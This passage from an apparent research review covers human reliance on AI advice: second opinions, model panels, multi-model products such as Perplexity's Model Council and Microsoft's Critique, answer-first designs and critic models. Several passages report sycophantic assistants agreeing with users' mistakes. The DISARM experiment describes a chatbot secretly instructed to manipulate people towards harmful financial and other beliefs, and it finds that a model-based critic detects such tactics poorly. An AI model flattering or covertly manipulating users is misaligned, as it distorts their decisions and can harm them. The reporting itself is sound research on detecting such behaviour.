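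Few participants can have read the reviews in full, since they spent about 5 to 8 seconds on each one and most people need more than a minute to read 280 words. Someone who decides that quickly may treat a second verdict as a signal to trust the AI less, whereas a person choosing a medical treatment might stop and compare the reasons. Lu and colleagues warn against applying the results to high-stakes decisions. The experiments are best read as a test of verdicts shown without reasons to people in a hurry, as some users of AI assistants are.

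### Second opinions on request

People in these experiments followed the AI somewhat more when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. Lu and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, in which 336 new participants judged the same reviews and some could choose when to see a second opinion. A control group saw only the AI's verdicts, and two other groups also had a "Request" button that revealed a verdict from one of the 77% peers or one of the 30% peers.

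Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance rose (*d* = 0.12 with the 77% peers and 0.16 with the 30% peers), over-reliance did not fall significantly, and accuracy did not change detectably. Only about a third of the participants ever pressed the button.

The researchers then matched each person who had used it with a control-group member of similar age, gender, education, programming knowledge and score on a short reasoning test. The 31 people who had consulted the 77% peers followed wrong AI verdicts 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches. Their under-reliance did not rise significantly, and the reported accuracy figures imply that it was about 20% in both groups. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 people who had consulted the 30% peers, over-reliance also fell but under-reliance rose,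 and accuracy did not change significantly.

The result for the 77% peers is the most encouraging in the three experiments, but it has a self-selection problem. People chose whether to press the button, and those who did had less education and programming knowledge on average. Matching can correct for these recorded differences, but not for how much each person already distrusted the AI. A sceptical participant would probably have pressed the button more often and rejected more wrong verdicts even without it. The control group had no button, so nobody knows which of its members would have used one.

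If people had only become more sceptical, they should also have rejected more correct verdicts, and there was no sign of that in the matched comparison. But 31 people are too few to rule out a modest increase. The standard deviations in the comparison match single yes-or-no decisions, so the sample size used in the test appears to have been 155 decisions instead of 31 people, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

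Participants were also not very good at choosing when to ask. Those who used the button to consult the 77% peers pressed it on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. With the 30% peers, the figures were 43% and 37%. The overall difference could be due to chance. A button is likely to be even less effective against sycophancy, since the user with the soup would see little point in pressing it.

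### Panels of three and five

If one second opinion mostly adds doubt, several might give people a clearer signal. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of AI advisers with 348 people from Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

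The experiment used the judge-advisor procedure. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the profile. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%). GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the three details that had most influenced that prediction. Participants could not ask follow-up questions. Advisers in a panel appeared one at a time, and participants had to tick the details mentioned in each one's advice before continuing, so they probably read the advice more carefully than most chat product users would.

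In the first study, 260 participants received advice from one, three or five advisers. Before any advice, they were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three, still below the 70% that participants would have scored by copying any one adviser. Panel size made no detectable difference to accuracy in the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task, although the difference was close to significant in the dating task (*p* = 0.064).

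Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of further improvement to confusion when a large panel splits. With five advisers, people's accuracy improved in all three tasks after a 4–1 split, but in none after a 3–2 split. The advisers' overlapping errors may also have contributed. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, for example, three advisers would be worth about 1.5 independent ones and five about 1.7, so the last two would add little even for a person who combined the advice perfectly.

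### How unanimity affects people who are right

The clearest effect in the panel study came from how much the advisers agreed. The next table covers participants who had three advisers and whose first answer differed from the advisers' majority answer. The last two columns give RAIR and RSR.

| Task | Panel | Switched to a right majority | Kept their answer against a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
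| Income | unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | split 2–1 | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | split 2–1 | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | split 2–1 | 37% | 65% |

In the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong. When one adviser disagreed with the other two, they kept it 60% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so the dissenting adviser always agreed with the participant's first answer. Unanimous groups of people can also sway someone who is right. In Solomon Asch's study of conformity, which Tsuchiya and Baba cite as background, participants gave an obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials after everyone around them had given it.

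A dissenting adviser also supported people who were wrong. In the income task, people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% of the time when one adviser shared their mistake. A single sycophantic model on a panel could therefore be enough to keep a user from accepting a correction. For example, a user who wants to keep the soup might reject two models' advice to throw it out if a third model's advice is to boil it instead.

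The researchers did not assign cases to unanimous or split panels at random. The decision trees tend to agree on clear-cut profiles and to be wrong together on misleading ones, such as a person with a well-paid job title who earned little. Someone who starts with the right answer on a misleading profile may have guessed and may give it up easily. Part of the gap between 21% and 60% may therefore come from the cases themselves. But the direction was the same in all three tasks, and both columns of the table changed as they would if people treated unanimity as evidence.

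Following a unanimous panel helped participants on average, because unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants. The danger is that all the advisers may share an error, which is likely to happen more often with language models whose mistakes overlap.

Panels also changed people's confidence, which in the income task rose from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6 when three advisers agreed, and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when they split. Few people reported feeling pressured, with average ratings of 1.1 to 1.6 on a similar scale, even when they changed most of their answers to match a unanimous panel. Asking users whether they felt pressured may therefore miss much of a panel's influence.

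In a second study with 88 new participants, the researchers gave the three advisers names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. These changes did not detectably affect accuracy or reliance. Participants in the dating task found the human-like advisers more useful, and those in the income task felt more in control of their decisions. Designers have little reason to expect personas to make a panel a better or worse check.

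### Several answers from one model

An easier way to get several answers is to ask the same model repeatedly. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether people would see a model's limits more clearly if they saw how much its answers varied. Nineteen participants, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question with the help of GPT-4. They saw one response in one condition and ten in each of two others, one of which highlighted similar passages in colour.

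The questionnaires showed no significant differences in trust, mental workload or how human the system seemed. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a large effect. The interviews are more useful to a designer because they show how people interpreted the repetition. After seeing the same main answer ten times, one participant said, "I wouldn't even check Google. I would assume that it's correct."

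It is risky to infer that an answer is correct because several responses agree, since a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact. Swoopes and colleagues print ten responses to a riddle that asks which of three women, Keira, Clarissa or Olive, had an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa. Eight responses begin by naming Keira, although some of them later contradict themselves, and only two begin with Clarissa. A user who counted the opening answers as votes would choose the wrong woman.

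Some participants took the variation among responses as a warning. One said that a single response would have been easier to trust, whereas conflicting ones suggested that the model had no idea. Others took the variation as a sign of wide knowledge or found it human-like. A participant who asked for advice on work-life balance liked having many responses because "I can always find some information that I really approve of." A long list may give users who already hope for a particular answer more chances to find it.

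Earlier evidence suggests that conflicting answers can make people more careful. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people to read one, two or three passages about which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science. The researchers had edited the passages from GPT-3.5 answers. Some gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. Participants who read conflicting passages rated the AI's ability lower but scored higher on questions about what they had read. These effects were stronger with two passages than with three, and reading three could lower comprehension. The study used a single question and measured comprehension, so it doesn't show that people made better decisions. Newer models are also much less likely to get such a question wrong.

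More recent work supports the idea that people notice inconsistency more readily than error. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants relied on incorrect responses about 80% of the time, but on inconsistent ones about 62%. Showing a contradiction can therefore reduce reliance where a wrong answer on its own would not. As in the film-review experiments, readers cannot tell from the contradiction alone which claim is right.

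### Products that show several answers

Three existing products collect answers from more than one model. They differ in whether they show users the answers themselves, a summary, or both.

Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced Model Council in February 2026. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* describes it as a way to spare people from switching between models and comparing the answers themselves. Castellano's *What is Model Council?*, a page in Perplexity's help centre, explains that the feature sends a question to three models of the user's choice at once. A synthesizer then reviews the replies and writes one combined answer that shows where they agree and differ. The feature is available only on the web and only to subscribers to Perplexity Max ($200 a month or $2,000 a year) and Enterprise Max. The help page's example models, Claude Opus 4.6,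 GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer their makers' newest, so the line-up and terms may have changed.

Microsoft has a feature with the same name in Researcher, a part of Copilot that writes research reports from the web and a company's documents. The feature gives the same question to GPT and Claude models, keeps each full report, and adds a summary of what the reports agree on, where they differ and what appears in only one. Users need a Copilot licence and a place in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and their organisation's administrator must allow Anthropic's models.

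The French government's compar:IA is a free website where users can compare AI models without an account. Users type a question and see replies from two unnamed models side by side (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). They can continue the conversation, react to individual messages and vote for the reply they prefer. The site then reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy each reply used. By February 2026 it offered 104 models and had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes since its launch in October 2024.

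The compar:IA service exists mainly to collect data on French speakers' preferences, which developers can use to train and evaluate models. It therefore asks people which reply they prefer but doesn't tell them which is correct, so they can vote for the more flattering one. Hiding the models' names stops a famous brand from swaying the comparison. But the service is a poor place to check advice about a private medical or financial problem, because users must consent to the reuse of their data. Termignon and colleagues publish the conversations after an automated filter removes the roughly 5% that appear to contain personal information.

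Microsoft's design and Perplexity's both depend on a summary. Two research reports may run to many pages each, and few people will compare them line by line, so a reader may notice a contradiction on page six only because the summary points it out. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest organising advisers' reasons for easier comparison, or letting the advisers debate and then summarising the arguments, but they also warn that filtering out too much disagreement could encourage over-reliance.

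Suppose two models say that ten minutes of boiling will make the soup safe and a third says to throw it out because of the toxins. A summary might read:

> The models agree that boiling kills bacteria and most recommend a full ten minutes. One takes a more cautious view.

Each statement in the summary is accurate, but the reader would not learn that one model considers the soup unsafe to eat even after boiling, or why. The summary makes a 2–1 split look much like a unanimous panel with a small reservation. If people respond to the summary as they responded to unanimous panels in the income task, many will give up a correct suspicion that the soup is unsafe. None of the experiments above tested summaries, so the size of this effect is unknown.

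The summarising model can also make mistakes. It may share the majority's error and so play down the dissent. If it wrote one of the answers, it may favour that one, since models tend to accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models'. It may also mistake two wordings of the same advice for a disagreement. Readers can catch these mistakes only if they have access to the original answers, which Microsoft's version keeps.

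Agreement between models also needs careful presentation. The Perplexity help page advises readers to "Move forward with confidence" where the models agree and to dig deeper where they disagree. Digging deeper into disagreements is sensible, but the advice about agreement goes too far for models with correlated errors.

### Laying out the answers

No experiment has compared these layouts in ordinary conversations with an assistant, so the following choices are inferences from simpler tasks.

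A product should probably not show a second answer to every question. In the film-review experiments, constant second opinions made people doubt right and wrong answers alike. The product can instead run the second model in the background and display its answer only when it would lead the user to do something different. Different wording or an extra detail would not count, but "throw it out" versus "boil it" would. With the previous section's illustrative figures for correlated models, the product would show a second answer for about 12% of questions. This does not remove the under-reliance problem, since the first answer will often be right when the two disagree, but it spares users many unnecessary second opinions.

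A request button is useful for people who know that a decision matters. It shouldn't be the only way to see a disagreement, because few participants used one and a flattered user has little reason to press it.

Showing one other answer is a reasonable default, and a product should probably show no more than two others at once. The panel study found some benefit from three advisers in total and no further benefit from five. If the first two models disagree, a third could help show which view is more common, but the product should not present its vote as decisive. A company can easily add models that give similar answers, and Tsuchiya and Baba point out that several AI agents could create an artificial majority to steer users.

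The second answer should include its main reason, in about as much space as the first answer gives to its own. Lu and colleagues suggest showing the reasoning behind second opinions because a verdict alone gives people so little information. Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggested that people may also favor a long, fluent first answer over a short dissent.

Ideally, the notice names the exact claim on which the answers differ, so that the user knows what to check. For the soup, it could read:

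> **Two models gave different answers about whether this soup is safe.**
> According to the first, boiling it for ten minutes will make it safe because heat kills bacteria.
> According to the second, it should be thrown out because some bacteria leave toxins that boiling does not destroy.
> The question to check before eating is whether toxins in food left out overnight can survive boiling.

The notice gives the user a question to look up instead of a choice between two authorities, and it leaves open which answer is right. The full answers should be available directly below it. If there are three answers, the notice should state the minority's conclusion and reason as plainly as the majority's, and a model that wrote none of the answers should draft it. A developer can check the drafting by giving the model sets of answers with known disagreements and counting how many of those disagreements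 appear in the notice.

When the answers agree, the product can leave this unmentioned or add a short line such as "A second model gave the same answer." It should avoid ticks, scores and words such as "verified", which suggest that someone has checked the facts. If both models relied on the same web page, the line should include that fact.

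## Asking people to answer before they see the advice

The layouts in the previous section are meant for users who have not yet committed to either of the two answers. A product could instead ask for the user's own answer first. It could also collect the user's judgement and the model's separately, and bring in a third party when the two differ. Medicine has the longest record of testing these arrangements.

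The order matters because of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they consider. People who read the advice first may anchor on a mistake in it, but if they answer first, they may anchor on their own mistake and dismiss advice that would have corrected it.

### Advice first or doctor first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool flagged the findings it considered likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags together with the image. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before the flags appeared, and could then revise it.

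Radiologists who immediately saw the tool's flag on a finding reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. On findings where experts usually agree, those who answered first were more accurate when the tool was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). These gaps are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they suggest that answering first reduced errors from following wrong advice and increased errors from rejecting correct advice.

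The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, including about 5% of those where they and the tool differed. They also rated the tool as less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to say they would consult a colleague. Committing to an answer seems to have made them less interested in any further opinion.

A later trial used a language model, a customised version of GPT-4 (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Seventy US doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. In one group, 27 doctors could read the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 wrote their own answers using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which gave its own analysis and compared it with theirs. Graders scored the results without knowing where each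 answer came from.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references only | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the model's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). The trial therefore does not support the idea that doctors do better when they commit to an answer first. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the model's analysis, so some of their improvement may come simply from taking a second look at the case.

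The doctors' answers also influenced the model, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% of the time when the model had answered first. Everett and colleagues, who link this effect to sycophancy, chose the comparison after the trial, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A product that asks for the user's answer first needs to keep that answer out of the models' prompts, since an instruction to ignore it may not work.

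### How often doctors change their minds

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals assessed knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy videos. In every study, participants recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI system's opinion and then made a final decision. Most of the AI opinions were simulated to be right about 80% of the time.

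Each of the three judgements can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Misuse is the pattern in which a doctor starts right, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong. Disuse is the pattern in which a doctor starts wrong, receives right advice and stays wrong. Cabitza and colleagues compare each mistake with its successful counterpart:

- Automation bias = ln(odds of misuse / odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice)
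- Self-anchoring bias = ln(odds of disuse / odds of switching from a wrong answer to right advice)

For a pattern that occurs *n* times in *N* decisions, the odds are *n* / (*N* − *n*). A score of zero means that the mistake and its counterpart are equally common, and a positive score means the mistake is more common. The invented table in the first section has 3 cases of misuse and 2 of keeping a right answer, so its automation bias is ln[(3/47) / (2/48)] = 0.43. It has 6 cases of disuse and 9 of switching to right advice, so its self-anchoring bias is −0.48, and on both measures the imaginary users deferred too easily.

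The doctors did the opposite. Their pooled automation bias was −1.50 and their self-anchoring bias 0.70, according to the article's summary table (its text gives −1.83 and 0.56). They kept a right answer roughly four to six times as often as they gave it up, but they also kept a wrong answer nearly twice as often as they corrected it. When the AI contradicted them, they stuck to their own view 72% of the time. Their accuracy still rose by 3.5 points, or 2 according to the abstract. The results varied considerably between studies, and the seven specialists who read spinal X-rays corrected their mistakes more often than they kept them.

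The article also reports an "appropriate reliance" of 28%. Its definition counts a case where the doctor and the AI are both right as a success only if the doctor becomes more confident, so the figure does not mean that doctors handled the other 72% of cases badly. The users in the invented table had an appropriate reliance of 72% by the simpler definition, but they could score anywhere from 22% to 82% by this one, depending on how their confidence changed. RAIR and RSR are easier to interpret.

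Because all the participants answered first, these studies cannot show that the order caused their stubbornness. Doctors may discount AI advice in any order.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who are willing to change their minds still have to judge how much the advice adds to what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimate of how likely each condition was, and treated the combined opinion of five specialists as the right answer.

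The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was unsure. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

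To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how each radiologist combined the two sources:

log-odds after advice = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds before advice)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. An ideal reasoner would give the AI's evidence and their own reading a weight of 1 each, and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.88. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

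Suppose one patient in ten has a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%. The AI examines the same image and estimates 30%. A radiologist who treats that estimate as separate evidence will take it as a further sign of disease, because it is well above the usual 10%. The radiologist's own estimate would then rise to 79% if the AI's were given full weight, or to 59% at a weight of 0.26. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and is lower than the radiologist's, so the radiologist should probably stay at 50% or come down.

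The real radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, their own estimates rose on average, whereas the researchers' ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Double counting can make people less accurate than they would be without the advice, while giving advice too little weight only wastes some of its value.

A chat user can make the same error without any numbers. Someone who has read a blog post that recommends boiling old soup may ask an assistant that finds the same post and repeats its advice. The user then seems to have two sources but has only one. Asking the user to answer first would not prevent this. In one part of the radiology experiment, participants read fifty cases alone and then again with the AI, and across the whole experiment the researchers found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality. Telling the user where each answer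 came from addresses the problem more directly.

### Making people think first

Asking people to answer before they see advice is one kind of cognitive forcing, the use of design features that interrupt quick decisions and make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds with 199 online workers, who were shown pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some participants answered before seeing a simulated AI's advice, some pressed a button to see it, and some waited 30 seconds for it.

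Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't, so these designs may help least the users who accept answers most readily.

Later work found that the extra caution also applies to good advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. In one of their three experiments, participants answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them. They followed the prediction less than when it appeared with the photographs from the start, and their overall accuracy did not change detectably. They were more confident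 when they rejected wrong advice, but not when they accepted right advice.

The AI in that study was right 92.5% of the time. At that accuracy, a one-point rise in under-reliance cancels a twelve-point fall in over-reliance, so a design that makes people more sceptical of everything is unlikely to help. The finding is also relevant to the previous section's suggestion of showing a second answer only when it disagrees with the first, because users who have already committed to an answer may resist the correction.

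Another approach gives people part of the reasoning and leaves them to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced over-reliance in two studies, one of finding the shortest path through a network and one of correcting spelling and grammar. A second opinion could name the claim to check without giving a full counter-argument, but a user in a hurry might then ignore it.

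### Separate judgements with a tie-break

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, object to having a person decide after the AI has given advice, because the person must then tell good advice from bad, which people do poorly. This order may also erode people's own skills over time. They instead test a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system judge the case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides.

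The researchers tested this procedure on existing data rather than live. They recombined judgements that people had made without AI advice, taken from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 points overall. The next table shows how the two procedures handled cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

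| Who resolved the disagreement | Final answer right when the AI was right | Final answer right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without seeing the AI's advice | 71% | 47% |

The first row gives the RAIR and RSR of people who received advice, which are close to the 30% and 72% that Schemmer and colleagues found for hotel reviews. People who had already answered mostly kept their answer. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI much more often when the AI was right.

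However, the tie-breakers also sided with the AI more often when it was wrong. On all the cases that the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A product that used the tree to catch an assistant's errors would do worse at that than one that showed people the assistant's advice.

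The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the tree needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. On a yes-or-no question, its result is the same as a majority vote between two people and the AI, so some of the gain may come from having a third judgement. If people are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a* and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

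The formula gives a combined accuracy of 83% when people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. In the hotel-review data, people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the formula gives 69%, far below the AI alone. The tree works best when the people in it are good at the task, and chat users often are not.

### What carries over to a chat user

No experiment has compared these orders in ordinary conversations that include an assistant and a second model. Lu and colleagues suggested that future research combine cognitive forcing with second opinions. Until someone tests the combination, designers have to extrapolate from studies of professionals reading scans and online workers judging pictures.

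A product could imitate the tree by letting a second model break ties between the user and the assistant. Suppose each model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, both are wrong on 5%, and the user is independently right on 60%. The three-way vote would be right 85% + (0.6 × 10%) = 91% of the time, only one point more than the assistant alone. Sycophancy makes this design worse, because when the assistant agrees with the user's mistake, there is no tie to break and the product never consults the second model. The product should therefore run the second model even when the user and the assistant agree.

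The doctors' stubbornness may not carry over to chat either. They were defending professional judgements against short verdicts, whereas assistants argue at length. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments also answered first, but many gave up right answers after a conversation. Recording an answer first is therefore weak protection against a persuasive assistant.

Many chat users already state their view in their question, as the soup user did by announcing a plan to boil the soup. The product doesn't need to ask these users to answer first. When it restates the question neutrally for the second model, it can save the user's view and later show how each answer compares with it.

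A compulsory question is hard to justify for users who have not stated a view. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine may have only a guess, and recording it could make them attached to it. They may also leave instead of answering. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), a researcher named Riva says that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, while professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate them. This is an expert's opinion, not a measured dropout rate, but it fits the poor ratings that Buçinca and colleagues recorded.

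An optional question is a reasonable compromise for decisions with serious consequences. The product can ask it while the models are preparing their answers, so that answering adds little delay:

> While the answers load: what are you leaning towards?
> Eat the soup / Throw it out / Not sure

The "not sure" option matters because it spares people from committing to a guess. Neither model should see the reply.

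The worst time to ask users for their view is probably after they have read the assistant's answer but before they see the second opinion. A button such as "Are you happy with this answer?" would invite them to adopt the assistant's view, and they might then defend it against the correction. If the product has already detected that the two answers conflict, it should show both together before asking the user to decide.

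## Using a second model as a critic

A second model can also act as a critic, commenting on the first answer instead of giving its own. A product could have the critic revise the answer before the user sees it, so that the soup user reads only "throw it out". The critic could instead leave the answer unchanged and attach a comment to the sentence about boiling. Or the product could have two models argue, one for boiling the soup and one against, and let the user decide.

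A critic can identify the exact step that went wrong, which a separate answer may not reveal. But reading the first answer may influence the critic, so it should produce its own answer before seeing that one.

### Revising the answer before the user sees it

In March 2026, Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, its report-writing tool. A GPT model drafts the report and Claude reviews it before delivery, according to a Microsoft help page. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on the company's blog, gauravanand (2026) says the reviewer checks that the sources are reliable, that the report covers the whole request and that every key claim has a citation. The reviewer then writes an improved version.

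Microsoft tested the feature on the DRACO benchmark, which researchers at Perplexity and elsewhere built from real requests to Perplexity's research tool. It has 100 research tasks, each with about 39 marking criteria written with the help of experts (*DRACO*, 2026). About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy. A language model judges whether the report meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, minus deductions for faults such as dangerous medical advice, as a percentage of the maximum.

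Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the DRACO paper. Microsoft also reports this lead as 13.88%, which is the difference as a percentage of Perplexity's score. Scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. The Perplexity system scored 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro, 75.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4 with GPT-5.2. Microsoft used GPT-5.2 as the judge, so its own system scored about 57.4. Comparing that with the 70.5 in the paper's main results would wrongly make Microsoft's system look worse than Perplexity's.

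The two products also differ in their search tools and much else, so the 7-point lead doesn't measure the value of a critic. Microsoft's comparison of Researcher with and without Critique is more informative. The critic raised scores for breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58. These gains are statistically significant but modest, and factual accuracy, which matters most for over-reliance, improved the least of the three. Microsoft did not report a test in which GPT reviewed its own draft, so some of the gain may come from a second pass by any model, including the one that wrote the draft.

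DRACO scores reports but does not measure users' reliance on them, since nobody in the test read a report and decided whether to believe it. Better answers can still help users whose habits stay the same. In the first section's table, for example, users were right 72% of the time with an assistant that was right 80% of the time. If a critic raised the assistant's accuracy to 90%, the same users would be right 78.5% of the time. They would still accept four out of five of the remaining wrong answers, which might be harder to spot because two models had missed them.

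A critic can also spoil good answers. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and its critic corrects 30% of the wrong answers but ruins 3% of the right ones. The corrections add 3 percentage points to accuracy and the new mistakes remove 2.7, so accuracy rises by only 0.3 points for the price of running a second model. A designer should count both kinds of change on questions with known answers before turning on hidden revision.

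Hidden revision also conceals disagreement between the models. If the draft recommended boiling and the critic changed it to "throw it out", the user sees only one confident answer. Some users may not know that a second model was involved. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, Critique runs automatically when an organisation has enabled Anthropic's models, although the company's other help page tells users to select it from a menu. It is sensible to let the critic fix citations, arithmetic and omissions silently, but to tell the user whenever its revision would change what they do.

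### Comments that the user reads

The most encouraging evidence for visible comments comes from an experiment on manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to steer people towards a harmful belief, such as one favouring high-risk financial decisions. Participants rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of seven to ten messages.

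For 238 of the participants, the chat window included an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, any reply that used a manipulative tactic had small tags under it labeling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open the reply to see the phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic (flattery, for example) and an explanation of the hidden aim it might serve.

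Participants without the warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's target belief, compared with 3.3 points for those with them. The difference, adjusted for topic, was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). This is a large effect for an addition to a chat window, and because participants were randomly assigned, the warnings probably caused it.

However, the warnings came from the chatbot's own plans, not from a second model. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and hidden aim to use, if any, and DISARM displayed information from that plan. A critic in a real product would have only the text of the conversation. Smith and colleagues tested this by asking a language model to label the tactics in 100 replies that two of the researchers had also labelled. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the researchers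 was 0.01 to 0.11, while the researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate warnings can help, but a critic cannot yet produce them reliably.

The same warnings would probably do little about honest mistakes. An assistant that recommends boiling the soup because of a gap in its knowledge has no hidden aim to expose, and its explanation may contain no pressure. Sycophancy is a partial exception because a critic could flag the flattery, but an answer without flattery can still be wrong.

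The experiment also didn't test false alarms. Everyone talked to the manipulative chatbot, so any increase in distrust counted as a success. Participants who saw the warnings rated the chatbot as less capable, as well as less ethical and less reliable. If warnings make people doubt everything a chatbot tells them, people will rely too little on a chatbot that is honest. To test this, researchers would need to add groups with an honest chatbot and some mistaken warnings.

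Smith and colleagues classified the 1,927 messages that people in the group with warnings sent after choosing a topic. About 40% showed no resistance, 28% argued with the substance of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives, even though the warnings were about motives. A critic's comment may therefore help users more if it gives them a fact they can use in an argument than if it gives them a label such as "biased".

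In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version, participants used the tags inside the conversation but mostly ignored a detailed panel beside it. Some found the panel overwhelming, and the researchers removed it. A critic's comment should likewise sit directly under the sentence it concerns, with the details one click away.

### Wording a correction

Even a correct comment fails if readers do not realise that it is a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports an experiment on this with 300 people, 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. Participants read a language model's replies to a student preparing for an exam who had said something false. Their apparent task was to pick the best search terms from each reply, but they also rated the accuracy of the student's statement before and after reading.

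The researchers assigned each participant to one of four kinds of reply. Some replies refuted the statement explicitly, with phrases such as "is false". Others pushed back only indirectly, for example by calling it controversial or an oversimplification. A third kind praised or confirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly, and the rest only praised or confirmed it.

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statements. After reading indirect pushback, English speakers rated the statements as inaccurate 28.7% of the time and German speakers 28.6%. After explicit refutation, the figures were 46.7% and 43.8%, still less than half.

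Length may be part of the reason. The models' replies to this kind of request averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any pushback. The participants were also looking for search terms, not checking facts, and many were unfamiliar with the subjects. But the researchers had chosen replies in which the relevant phrases began in the first fifth of the text, so moving a correction to the top may not be enough.

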